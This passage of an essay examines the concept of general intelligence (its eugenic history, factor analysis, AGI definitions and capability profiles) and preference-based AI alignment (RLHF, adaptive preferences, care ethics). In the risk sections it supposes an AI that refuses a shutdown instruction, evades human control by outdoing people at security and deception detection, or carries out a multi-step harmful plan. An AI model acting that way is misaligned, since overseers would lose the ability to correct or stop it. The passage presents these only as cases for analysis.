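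Statisticians offered another approach. As Kabbach (2025) recounts in *Normality and the Turing Test*, the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet observed that many human attributes, such as height, form a bell curve around the average. Astronomers averaged repeated measurements of a star to reduce error, and Quetelet treated people similarly, as deviations from an ideal "average man". The English scientist Francis Galton applied the bell curve to mental ability, but he admired the people at its upper end rather than the average. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he argued that people inherit their ability and that it determines their success. Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", thought that poor people were poor because they were less intelligent, and that society should discourage them from having children.

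In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a single factor, *g*, to explain this. A year later the French psychologist Alfred Binet published a set of short, varied tests to identify children who needed special education. He did not design them to rank children precisely.

American psychologists who supported eugenics used the test to rank people anyway. Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version in 1916 and helped to establish the IQ score, which he believed measured innate ability. He predicted that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million American recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank "Nordic" people above other Europeans and above black Americans. According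 to Cave, his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews as the Nazis were gaining power in Germany. Brigham, who also created the SAT, the American college entrance test, later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Cave takes no side on the science of intelligence and doesn't think this history refutes it. The eugenicists relied on the claims that the tests measure one ability, that people are born with a fixed amount of it, and that those with more of it deserve more power. Spearman's correlations are relevant only to the first claim. An AI researcher can use them without believing anything about heredity or who deserves power.

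Still, Cave suspects that some of the old ranking survives in debates about AI. He quotes a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who wrote that everything civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Few people would have agreed in the eighteenth century, when writers put more emphasis on industry and frugality. Psychologists who study intelligence don't claim this either. Ian Deary says that intelligence tests leave out creativity, wisdom, leadership and charisma. A machine may well be able to outmanoeuvre governments, but we can't infer from its scores in mathematics that it would be a good leader.

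Cave also cites a study showing that academic fields that prize "brilliance", including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. This lends some support to Harding's worry, because the people who define machine intelligence come disproportionately from groups that benefited from the older definitions. Cave suggests that affluent white men fear superintelligence most because their position has rested on a claim to superior intelligence. The hoax manuscript discussed earlier made a much cruder claim of this sort. Cave doesn't test his hypothesis about who worries, and even if he is right, the machines could still be dangerous.

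### One factor and two explanations

Suppose many people take three tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for shapes, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.6. A statistician can summarize the results with the *first principal component*, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the share of the variance it holds is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

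For the three tests this is (1 + 2 × 0.6) / 3, or 73%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 33%.

Spearman would explain the 73% by a common cause. Each person has some amount of *g*, and each test also depends on a separate skill *s* that the other tests don't use:

score = √0.6 × g + √0.4 × s.

If g and the separate skills are independent and each has a variance of 1, any two tests correlate at √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6, as required.

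The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise with no general cause. Suppose people have 1,000 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 600 of them. Any two tests will then share about 360 abilities (60% of 600). If all the abilities matter equally, the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the number each one uses, or 360/600 = 0.6. The first component again accounts for 73% of the variance, although nobody in this imaginary population has a general ability.

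*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a capacity that causes the pattern. It lists further explanations that don't require such a capacity. One is mutualism, in which abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words and then reads even better.

Defenders of g have more evidence than a single table of correlations. Krakauer reports that the g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts education, health and performance at work. The first finding doesn't favour Spearman over Thomson. Suppose that two sets contain 13 tests each and that all the tests correlate at 0.6. Their totals will correlate at (13 × 0.6) / (1 + 12 × 0.6) = 0.95 under either model. In Thomson's model, this is because 13 random samples of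 the abilities cover nearly all of them. The second finding doesn't favour Spearman either, since many small abilities could be as useful in a job as one large one.

### How the concept reached AI

Early AI researchers didn't need to treat intelligence as a quantity. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and Kabbach argues that Turing had ordinary human intelligence in mind, including its mistakes. Placing simple programs and superhuman machines on a single scale requires a different definition of intelligence.

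The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter supplied one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected about 70 definitions, many from psychologists, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this into a formula. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

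where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

The weights can determine which agent counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other, so its total is 0.1 + 0.00625, or about 0.106. Agent B expects 0.5 and 1, for a total of 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.094. A is more intelligent by this measure, though B has the higher unweighted average reward.

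Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. One can accept Occam's razor as advice for choosing theories and still doubt that simple environments should count for more in judging a mind. In practice, nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

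Legg and Hutter derived this definition from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes expected reward, and it doesn't depend on Spearman's correlations. Researchers who use it therefore rely on the maximizer from the previous section, even when they appear to be discussing a separate concept. The measure is defined to put all agents on a single scale, so it can't be evidence that intelligence is one quantity.

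The link to psychometrics is more direct in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described an early version of GPT-4. The paper takes its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 academics, which describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted the statement during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and class in America. The statement also made claims about average IQ differences between racial groups.

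Bubeck and colleagues' experiments in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" did not depend on those claims. They showed that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and the results would be the same if the paper said "skill at new problems in many fields" instead of "general intelligence". The larger claim is in the title, and most of the debate that followed was about it.

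*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty colleagues, uses psychologists' methods as well as their vocabulary. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of mental tasks it can do and how well it does them. It bases its framework on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a hierarchy that psychologists built from a century of test results, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted tests that psychologists give to people, and scored each ability out of 10. The table shows the results they reported in October 2025.

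| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

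These scores apply only to the two models tested, not to newer ones. The uneven pattern is more instructive than the totals. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. The total also depends on weighting the ten abilities equally. If storing memories counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32 instead of 57.

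### What the scores of AI models show

In psychometrics, a general factor describes differences within a group of test-takers, so it can't be identified from the scores of one person or one machine. Researchers who look for such a factor in AI therefore need the scores of many models on many tests.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models from the repository Hugging Face on 12 tests. The initial sample had 3,862 models, but Ilić and Gignac removed those that looked like near-copies. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

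Ilić and Gignac expected four kinds of ability beneath the general factor, but that model gave impossible results (negative variances). A model with a single factor fitted poorly. They accepted a model with a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and extra correlations between three pairs of tests. They decline to call the general factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because none of the 12 tests involved spatial ability. Their last filter for near-copies relied on the language models' names and sizes, so language models that shared most of their training could remain in the sample under different names.

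In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic". They found three factors, comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), which together explained 82% of the variance. They acknowledge that the sample was small and the fit poor, though a second, Bayesian analysis produced a similar grouping.

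The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlate with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. Their results might fit the structure of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has a general factor above broad abilities. A single cause is harder to reconcile with the finding that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. This isn't very surprising, since such training rewards useful answers rather than accurate prediction of ordinary text, but it shows that developers can improve one ability while making another worse.

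Differences in models' size and release date could produce much of the general factor. If we tested a group of five-year-olds and adults, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size, because adults have larger vocabularies and bigger feet. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. Krakauer argues that later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that covers several years.

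Krakauer tries to reduce this problem by grouping the models by release period. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained only 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. He interprets the fall as a sign of specialization.

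The later group had only four models, however, and Krakauer says the result needs more data. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common, and it will usually account for much more. The benchmarks were also getting too easy. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are largely luck, which lowers the correlations even if the models are no more specialized than before.

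The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope α for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one for which α(C − D) is 2 should score 88%. The index can compare models that never took the same tests, provided that other models link the tests together, which is useful when benchmarks go out of date within a year or two. But the formula assumes one capability per model, so a steadily rising index doesn't show that there is only one. Testing that assumption requires checking whether certain models repeatedly beat their predicted scores on the same kinds of benchmark.

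### What a robust correlation is good for

Someone who relies on the concept of general intelligence can accept the points above about eugenics and Thomson and still use the correlations, which exist, can be checked by other teams, and are useful whatever causes them. Sailors were right to watch barometers even though barometers don't cause storms. If two tests correlate at 0.73, one accounts for about 53% of the variance in the other (0.73² ≈ 0.53). A safety team that sees a new model's mathematics score jump should therefore check its hacking skills as well.

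This defence is a sound reply to anyone who would reject the correlations because of Terman's politics. It is also a sound reply to critics who say that AI systems are merely collections of unrelated tricks, because such tricks would not produce correlations this high across hundreds of models.

The comparison with a barometer also shows the limits of the defence. Pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, and AI companies have good reasons to push up their benchmark scores. As Krakauer notes, laboratories know the benchmarks and optimize for them, which hardly ever happened in the populations that Spearman's successors studied. A company could raise a model's score in one subject by training it on that subject, and the old correlation would then overestimate its other abilities. If a company instead removed dangerous biological knowledge from an otherwise excellent model, the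 correlation would overestimate the danger.

The correlations don't support conclusions about superintelligence either. They describe differences among tested models, so they can't be used to predict what a machine far outside that range would be like. They also don't put people and machines on a common scale, because a general factor among models may weight abilities quite differently from one among people. Someone who argues that a machine will be to us as we are to mice has to support the comparison in some other way, for example by listing things the machine could do that we couldn't prevent.

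### What people mean by AGI

Researchers who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart classify definitions of AGI by the choices behind them. The table lists the main choices.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks matter | Most economically valuable work | Tasks that people value for other reasons too |
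| Physical skill | Required, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Not required |
| How it works | Processes like those in human minds | Results only |
| Breadth | Good at everything | Equal to people in overall effect, however its abilities are distributed |
| What has the intelligence | A single system | A group, such as a firm or all of humanity |
| Goals | Skill at reaching any given goal | Also the ability to judge which goals are worthwhile |
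| Measurement | Only what a test can measure now | Abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure |

A program might do the work of every accountant, lawyer and programmer but be unable to control a robot. If office work makes up enough of the economy, the program could be AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", but it would fail the coffee test. Ilić and Gignac mention a further meaning, proposed by Gignac and a colleague, that refers to positive correlations between test scores and not to a level of ability. By that meaning, a collection of weak models could show artificial general intelligence, as long as those that did better on one test tended to do better on the rest.

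Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that these choices are political because they reflect what somebody thinks is worth building. They apply this even to definitions that claim only to provide a common vocabulary. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, aims to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress, but the best vocabulary for one of those jobs may not be the best for another. The example is fair, but once people have agreed on a job, such as assessing the risk of cyberattacks, much of the choice becomes technical. A definition that ignored skill with computers would be bad for that job whatever anyone's politics, though values still determine which risks people assess first.

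The same paper criticizes researchers who look for a g factor in AI on the assumption that g is a real cause in people. Factor analysis can't rule out other causes, as Thomson's example shows, and the choice of tests brings in judgements about which human abilities count. Researchers can, more modestly, treat g as shorthand for the correlations. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this avoids the problem about causes.

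In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) uses several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based solely on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological test batteries or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be assessed under economic definitions without data on whether the systems had replaced workers. One person selected and scored all the definitions, so the exact results are provisional, but the spread among them is convincing. Whoever controls the definition can therefore influence when contracts and regulations tied to achieving AGI take effect. Aguilera Briones also notes that research on what a particular system might do can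 proceed without the term. Some critics want the field to drop AGI as a goal altogether.

### Two senses of intelligence in the risk argument

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that a similar ambiguity undermines the usual argument that AI could be catastrophic. One premise of that argument is that AI may become superintelligent, perhaps through an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve themselves, and that people will then lose control of it. Another is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's level of intelligence doesn't determine its goals.

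According to Müller and Cannon, the premise about superintelligence is plausible only for *general* intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about whether a goal is worth pursuing. They find orthogonality plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They argue that the conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and that at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

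The standard example of misaligned AI is a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. If it can outthink people on every subject, that includes ethics, so it should be able to ask whether making paperclips is worth destroying the planet. If it can't, people are still better than it at something important. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the related observation that definitions like Legg and Hutter's treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals and leave out the choice of goals.

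The mathematician Olle Häggström argues, against Müller and Cannon, that the case for catastrophe survives their distinction. One reply is that thinking about a goal need not change it. A machine that considers whether making paperclips is worth destroying a planet has to judge by some standard, and that standard may be the number of paperclips. It could understand and explain every argument in moral philosophy without changing its goal, much as a con artist can understand why his victims would object and still cheat them.

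Whether this is possible depends on an old dispute in philosophy. Followers of David Hume hold that reason helps us satisfy our desires but can't by itself give us new ultimate ones. Their opponents think that a fully rational agent who recognized a moral reason would be motivated to act on it. If the opponents are right, Müller and Cannon have a strong case against the orthogonality thesis, at least for machines that are fully rational in this sense. But developers may build machines that aren't rational in this way, and a company that wanted an obedient product might prefer them.

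A defender can also give up general intelligence and keep the rest of the argument. People would lose control of a machine that beat them at the things control depends on, such as securing computers, detecting deception and coordinating a response, even if it wasn't wise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, doesn't require general intelligence for superintelligence. Carlsmith's argument doesn't need general intelligence either.

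Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but they don't think this damage would be due to superintelligence. Their criticism is therefore most effective against the short version of the argument, which uses the word "intelligence" for everything from playing chess to wisdom. If the argument is instead stated in terms of the specific abilities it depends on, the disagreement is about whether machines will have those abilities and whether people could still stop them.

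Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want developers to consider machines that can dissent from the goals people give them. Such a machine might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also refuse a reasonable instruction to shut down. Alignment researchers would want to know in advance which refusal was more likely.

### A profile of capabilities in given settings

The revised concept replaces an amount of intelligence with a *capability profile*. For each kind of task *k* and each setting *s*, the profile records

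p(k, s) = P(the system completes a task of kind k in setting s),

together with how uncertain the estimate is. A setting includes the system's tools, memory, time and computing power, the people and programs it works with, and any safeguards. When Hendrycks and colleagues report that they tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, they are describing part of a setting. A system that can't store memories may do much better on a month-long project once it can keep notes in a file.

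People with disabilities have long made a similar point about themselves. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite advocates who object that standard intelligence tests ignore how disabled people perform in a wider social context. A blind student may fail a printed test but excel at the same test in braille, so the printed score reflects the test's format as well as the student's ability. Harding recommends starting from experiences like these, because people whom a test serves badly have reason to notice its assumptions. For AI, this suggests that a low score on a test taken without tools or other aids is poor evidence that a system will be harmless when someone provides them.

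Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes further and treats intelligence as a judgement about how a system behaves in a situation, not as a property of the system. He illustrates how much the situation matters with horseshoe crabs, which have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* without anything like general intelligence. The comparison is a poor guide to AI risk, since people could lose control of a machine within decades. His definition also makes it difficult to say what stays the same when a company moves a model from one product to another. The model keeps its training, which partly explains why its profile in a new setting is somewhat predictable.

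A different simplification would keep only breadth. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure *generality*, meaning average performance over a stated range of tasks, without assuming that intelligence is a real underlying trait or that some fixed set of tests captures it. This is close to the revised concept, and it requires evaluators to specify the tasks. They add that an average can hide important differences, and propose a second measure based on how widely a system's successes spread across levels of difficulty. A smaller spread counts as more general.

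The second measure can give a weaker system a higher generality score. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.2, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. Publishing the whole profile avoids this problem.

A profile also distinguishes between systems with similar averages. Suppose that a harmful plan requires breaking into a computer, persuading an employee and remembering what happened over several weeks. One system succeeds at these steps 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, and another succeeds at each of them 60% of the time. The first has the higher average, 63% against 60%. But if success at each step is independent, the first system completes the plan about 8% of the time and the second about 22%. A criminal could make up for the first system's poor memory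 by keeping records for it, which could raise its chance of success to as much as 81%.

The general factor is still useful in this scheme for estimating entries that nobody has tested. A laboratory can't test every task in every setting, but a model that does well on twenty kinds of task will probably do well on the twenty-first. It should label such an estimate as a prediction, say which models the correlation came from, and test directly wherever a mistake would be dangerous.

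AI researchers can also train copies of the same test-taker differently, which Spearman and Thomson could not do with people. They could train one copy of a model intensively on mathematics, leave another alone, and compare the copies on two other tests that correlate about equally with the general factor. One test, such as programming, should share many skills with mathematics, and the other, such as interpreting poems, should share few. If the training raised a general capacity, both scores should improve by similar amounts, but if the correlations between tests come from overlapping skills, programming should improve much more. Defenders and critics of general intelligence would have to agree on the tests beforehand, because either side could otherwise explain away the result by saying that the tests shared more or fewer skills than they appeared to.

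## Human values

A capability profile describes what a system can do but not what it should do. To decide what it should do, alignment researchers usually turn to human values, which in practice they take from records of what people choose. Smart and colleagues surveyed 94 papers and found that most rely on preferences and few define value. Economists had also substituted preferences for values decades earlier, for reasons unrelated to machines.

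### From pleasure to recorded choices

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as pleasure, which they had no way to measure. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer choice that didn't depend on it. If a shopper buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, she has revealed a preference for tea, and an economist doesn't need to know what she feels when she drinks it. The theory required only that her choices be consistent, meaning that she wouldn't buy coffee on another day when she could have had tea for the same money.

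A shopper may buy tea because she likes it, because her doctor advised it, or because she is boycotting a coffee company. A grocer deciding how much tea to order can ignore her reason, but anyone who wants to know what she values has to consider it.

In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought a similar idea into AI with *inverse reinforcement learning*. A reinforcement learner normally receives a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell started from the behaviour and looked for a reward function that would make it optimal. If a driver always slows down near schools, a program might infer that her reward function penalises speed there.

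The inference is unreliable because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour. Allowing for human error adds to the ambiguity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about two people who act identically. One pursues what she wants, and the other wants the opposite but always chooses the worst means to it. A program can't determine which of them it is observing, even with a rule that favours simpler explanations.

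For language models, developers now rely on the method described earlier, in which a second model learns to predict what human raters prefer. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to revealed preference theory. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the method in 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without defining a good backflip in code.

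Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that

P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If a share *p* of the raters chooses A, A's lead is therefore r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula treats all disagreement as noise around a single scale. One person who wavers and picks B a fifth of the time produces the same lead as a hundred people, twenty of whom have a considered objection to A.

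The word "preference" also changed its meaning. A shopper chooses tea that she will pay for and drink herself, whereas a rater judges an answer to someone else's question and is seldom affected by the result. González Barman and colleagues point out that raters may favour short, simple answers to scientific questions even when these are misleading. Raters may also mark down the response "I don't know", which makes the model more likely to make something up.

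### Four theses and the objections to them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* divides preferentism into four theses. Few people hold all of them explicitly, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two.

| Thesis | Main objection | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. | Preferences come from reasons and values, and some of these have no common scale. | Models of how people evaluate and weigh options |
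| Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should hold AI to this standard. | The standard doesn't show which preferences are acceptable. | Reasoning about what one ought to prefer |
| A system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences. | Preferences change, depend on context and respond to other people. | The standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant |
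| A system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences. | Combined preferences may not track welfare or justice. | Norms that the people affected could agree on |

A preference is only a ranking of two options, so it doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Suppose a traveller picks a flight that is both cheaper and shorter than the alternative. An assistant booking her next trip needs to know which of these mattered to her, but it can't tell from her choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against one another where she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them, as in their example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom.

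The usual reward function also adds up a score for each moment, which makes promises awkward to represent. Handing over $20 is good if I promised it yesterday and pointless if I didn't, so a designer has to include the promise in the description of today's situation. A careful enough designer can do this, but only if they think of promises beforehand.

The thesis about combined preferences has an elegant argument behind it. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's decisions and each member's preferences all obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

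U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Training on comparisons doesn't compute Harsanyi's sum, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose that 60 people would each gain 1 unit from A over B and 40 would each lose 5. The total is 60 − 200 = −140, so the sum with equal weights is higher for B. But 60% of the raters choose A, so the reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B.

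The raters may also be answering different questions. Most people may say yes if a developer asks whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but some of them would say no if asked whether companies ought to offer one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for preference data. They think a single reward scale is adequate for buying groceries, planning a trip or checking homework, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. They also observe that raters already judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so what developers call learning human preferences is closer to teaching a role. This defends current practice, since developers could accept it and keep most of their code. But they would have to stop claiming that the score measures what people value, and someone would have to justify the standards in the raters'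 instructions.

### Preferences that adjust to the options

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's wants have shifted, without his noticing, to match what he can get, though he has learned nothing about the grapes. Elster called the result an *adaptive preference*. He distinguished it from the preference of someone who has tried both city and country life and knows which she likes. Her preference should survive a change in her options, whereas the fox might well want the grapes again if somebody lowered the branch.

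The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were a badly deprived group. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Nussbaum therefore judges preferences against a list of capabilities she thinks every person should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

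The same thing could happen to training data. Suppose a garment worker asks an AI assistant what to do about a supervisor who makes her stay late without pay. Answer A suggests ways to cope with tiredness, and answer B explains how to complain. The developer hires raters in her town, where one factory employs nearly everyone. Of these raters, 80% choose A, and many say unpaid overtime is just part of the job. Two years later, other employers have moved in, and only 40% of the raters choose A.

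The Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the first result and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for the later one. If the developer pools equal amounts of both, A has 60% of the choices and a lead of 0.41, which describes neither period. The developer cannot tell from the comparisons which figure to trust.

Training can magnify the difference. Developers usually penalize a model for drifting far from its original behaviour, with a penalty whose strength we can call λ. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the best it can do after training is to give them in the ratio

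P(A) / P(B) = e^((r_A − r_B) / λ).

When λ is 1, the model gives answer A 80% of the time, as often as the first raters chose it. When λ is 0.1, it gives answer A about a million times for each B. With the later data and the same λ, it gives answer B about 58 times for each A. A worker who asks the question will almost certainly get whichever answer most of the raters preferred, and she won't know that most raters in another group preferred the other answer.

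The later figure isn't necessarily the right one. Some of the early raters may have resented the overtime as much as anyone but thought that complaining would get the worker fired. Advising her not to complain makes sense in a town with one employer, and raters could do so without their own wants having adapted. Others may really have stopped minding the overtime. Both groups chose A, so the developer could tell them apart only by their reasons.

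One remedy is to train on what people would prefer if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when a preference rests on ignorance, for instance if the raters hadn't heard that unpaid overtime was illegal. But a rater might know the law and have stopped minding unpaid overtime. If new employers arrive and she changes her view, she hasn't corrected a factual mistake, so the developer can't use her informed preference to decide which of her two views counts.

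### In defence of counting choices

Anyone who discounts what the first raters said has to claim to know better than they do what is good for them. Husbands, doctors and colonial officials have often made that claim, sometimes with terrible results. Samuel Cartwright made it when he diagnosed people who fled slavery as ill. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her, a principle he called preference autonomy, but he would have corrected wants based on factual errors and excluded hostile ones.

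Feminist philosophers have raised the same worry. Uma Narayan wrote about women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who veil and live in partial seclusion. The women she describes knew what they lost and gained by the practice and were making the best bargain they could, though outsiders might take them for dupes of patriarchy. An AI system that treated their choices as symptoms of patriarchy would insult them and might get them into trouble with their families.

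Researchers can also check evidence about people's choices more easily than claims about their "real interests." Another team could repeat the count in the garment town and publish a correction if the 80% figure was wrong. If a company claimed that its model promotes flourishing, a critic would struggle to name a result that could disprove it.

These are strong reasons to keep asking people and to think hard before acting against their answers, but weaker reasons to define values as the aggregate of those answers. A developer can repeat the survey after the new employers arrive, or ask the raters for their reasons, without overriding anyone. The assistant could also suggest ways to cope and mention how to complain, leaving the choice to the worker.

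In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader looks for a position between deference and paternalism. She is concerned with preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably change if they could examine them in better ones. Outsiders who suspect that a preference fits this description have to test the suspicion by deliberating with the people concerned, and Khader doesn't conclude that such people can't think for themselves. In the garment town, outsiders would have to ask the workers about the overtime before deciding that their answers don't count.

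### Care in place of separate choosers

Preferentists start with individuals who already have preferences and ask how to satisfy or combine them, whereas care ethicists start with people who depend on one another. The psychologist Carol Gilligan opened the debate with *In a Different Voice* (1982), which criticized Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Kohlberg had built the scale from interviews with boys. One of his test questions was whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Jake, aged eleven, reasoned that a life is worth more than property. Amy, also eleven, looked for other ways to get the drug and worried about what would happen to the wife if her husband went to prison. Amy's reasoning scored lower than Jake's on Kohlberg's scale.

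Gilligan said she was describing a theme, not a sex, but many readers took her to mean that women think differently. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the available studies in 2000 and found only small differences between the sexes. Their finding doesn't refute Gilligan's criticism of the scale, because a scale can undervalue a way of reasoning regardless of who reasons that way.

The political theorist Joan Tronto treats care as work. She and Berenice Fisher divided it into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and finding out from the recipient whether it helped. Virginia Held argues that the independent chooser of liberal theory is an illusion, because anyone able to sign a contract was once a child someone looked after.

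An economist could reply that utility functions can include concern for others. Suppose a mother cares only about her child's welfare, so her utility equals the child's. Their combined utility is then twice the child's, and her own hunger does not reduce it. The formula represents her devotion accurately, but it gives no reason to ask whether anyone else should share the work of caring for the child.

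Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that people work out their values through care, as they notice that something matters, find words for it, commit themselves and coordinate with others. The values don't exist beforehand for a developer to collect. He mentions the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognize and organize against treatment they had long experienced. Before the phrase existed, a survey could hardly have asked for their preferences about it. Rousse worries that an assistant that drafts people's arguments will deprive them of practice at working out their values, though he reports no experiment testing this.

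Rousse's use of "care" is broader than Tronto's and covers anything that matters to someone. He grants that care in this sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business too. He accepts that a carer may act against a person's immediate preferences for her own good, which is what the defender of preferences feared. He therefore adds requirements of accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination. Tronto's last phase of care offers a more concrete check, because care that ignores the recipient's response is incomplete.

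### Hinton's AI mothers

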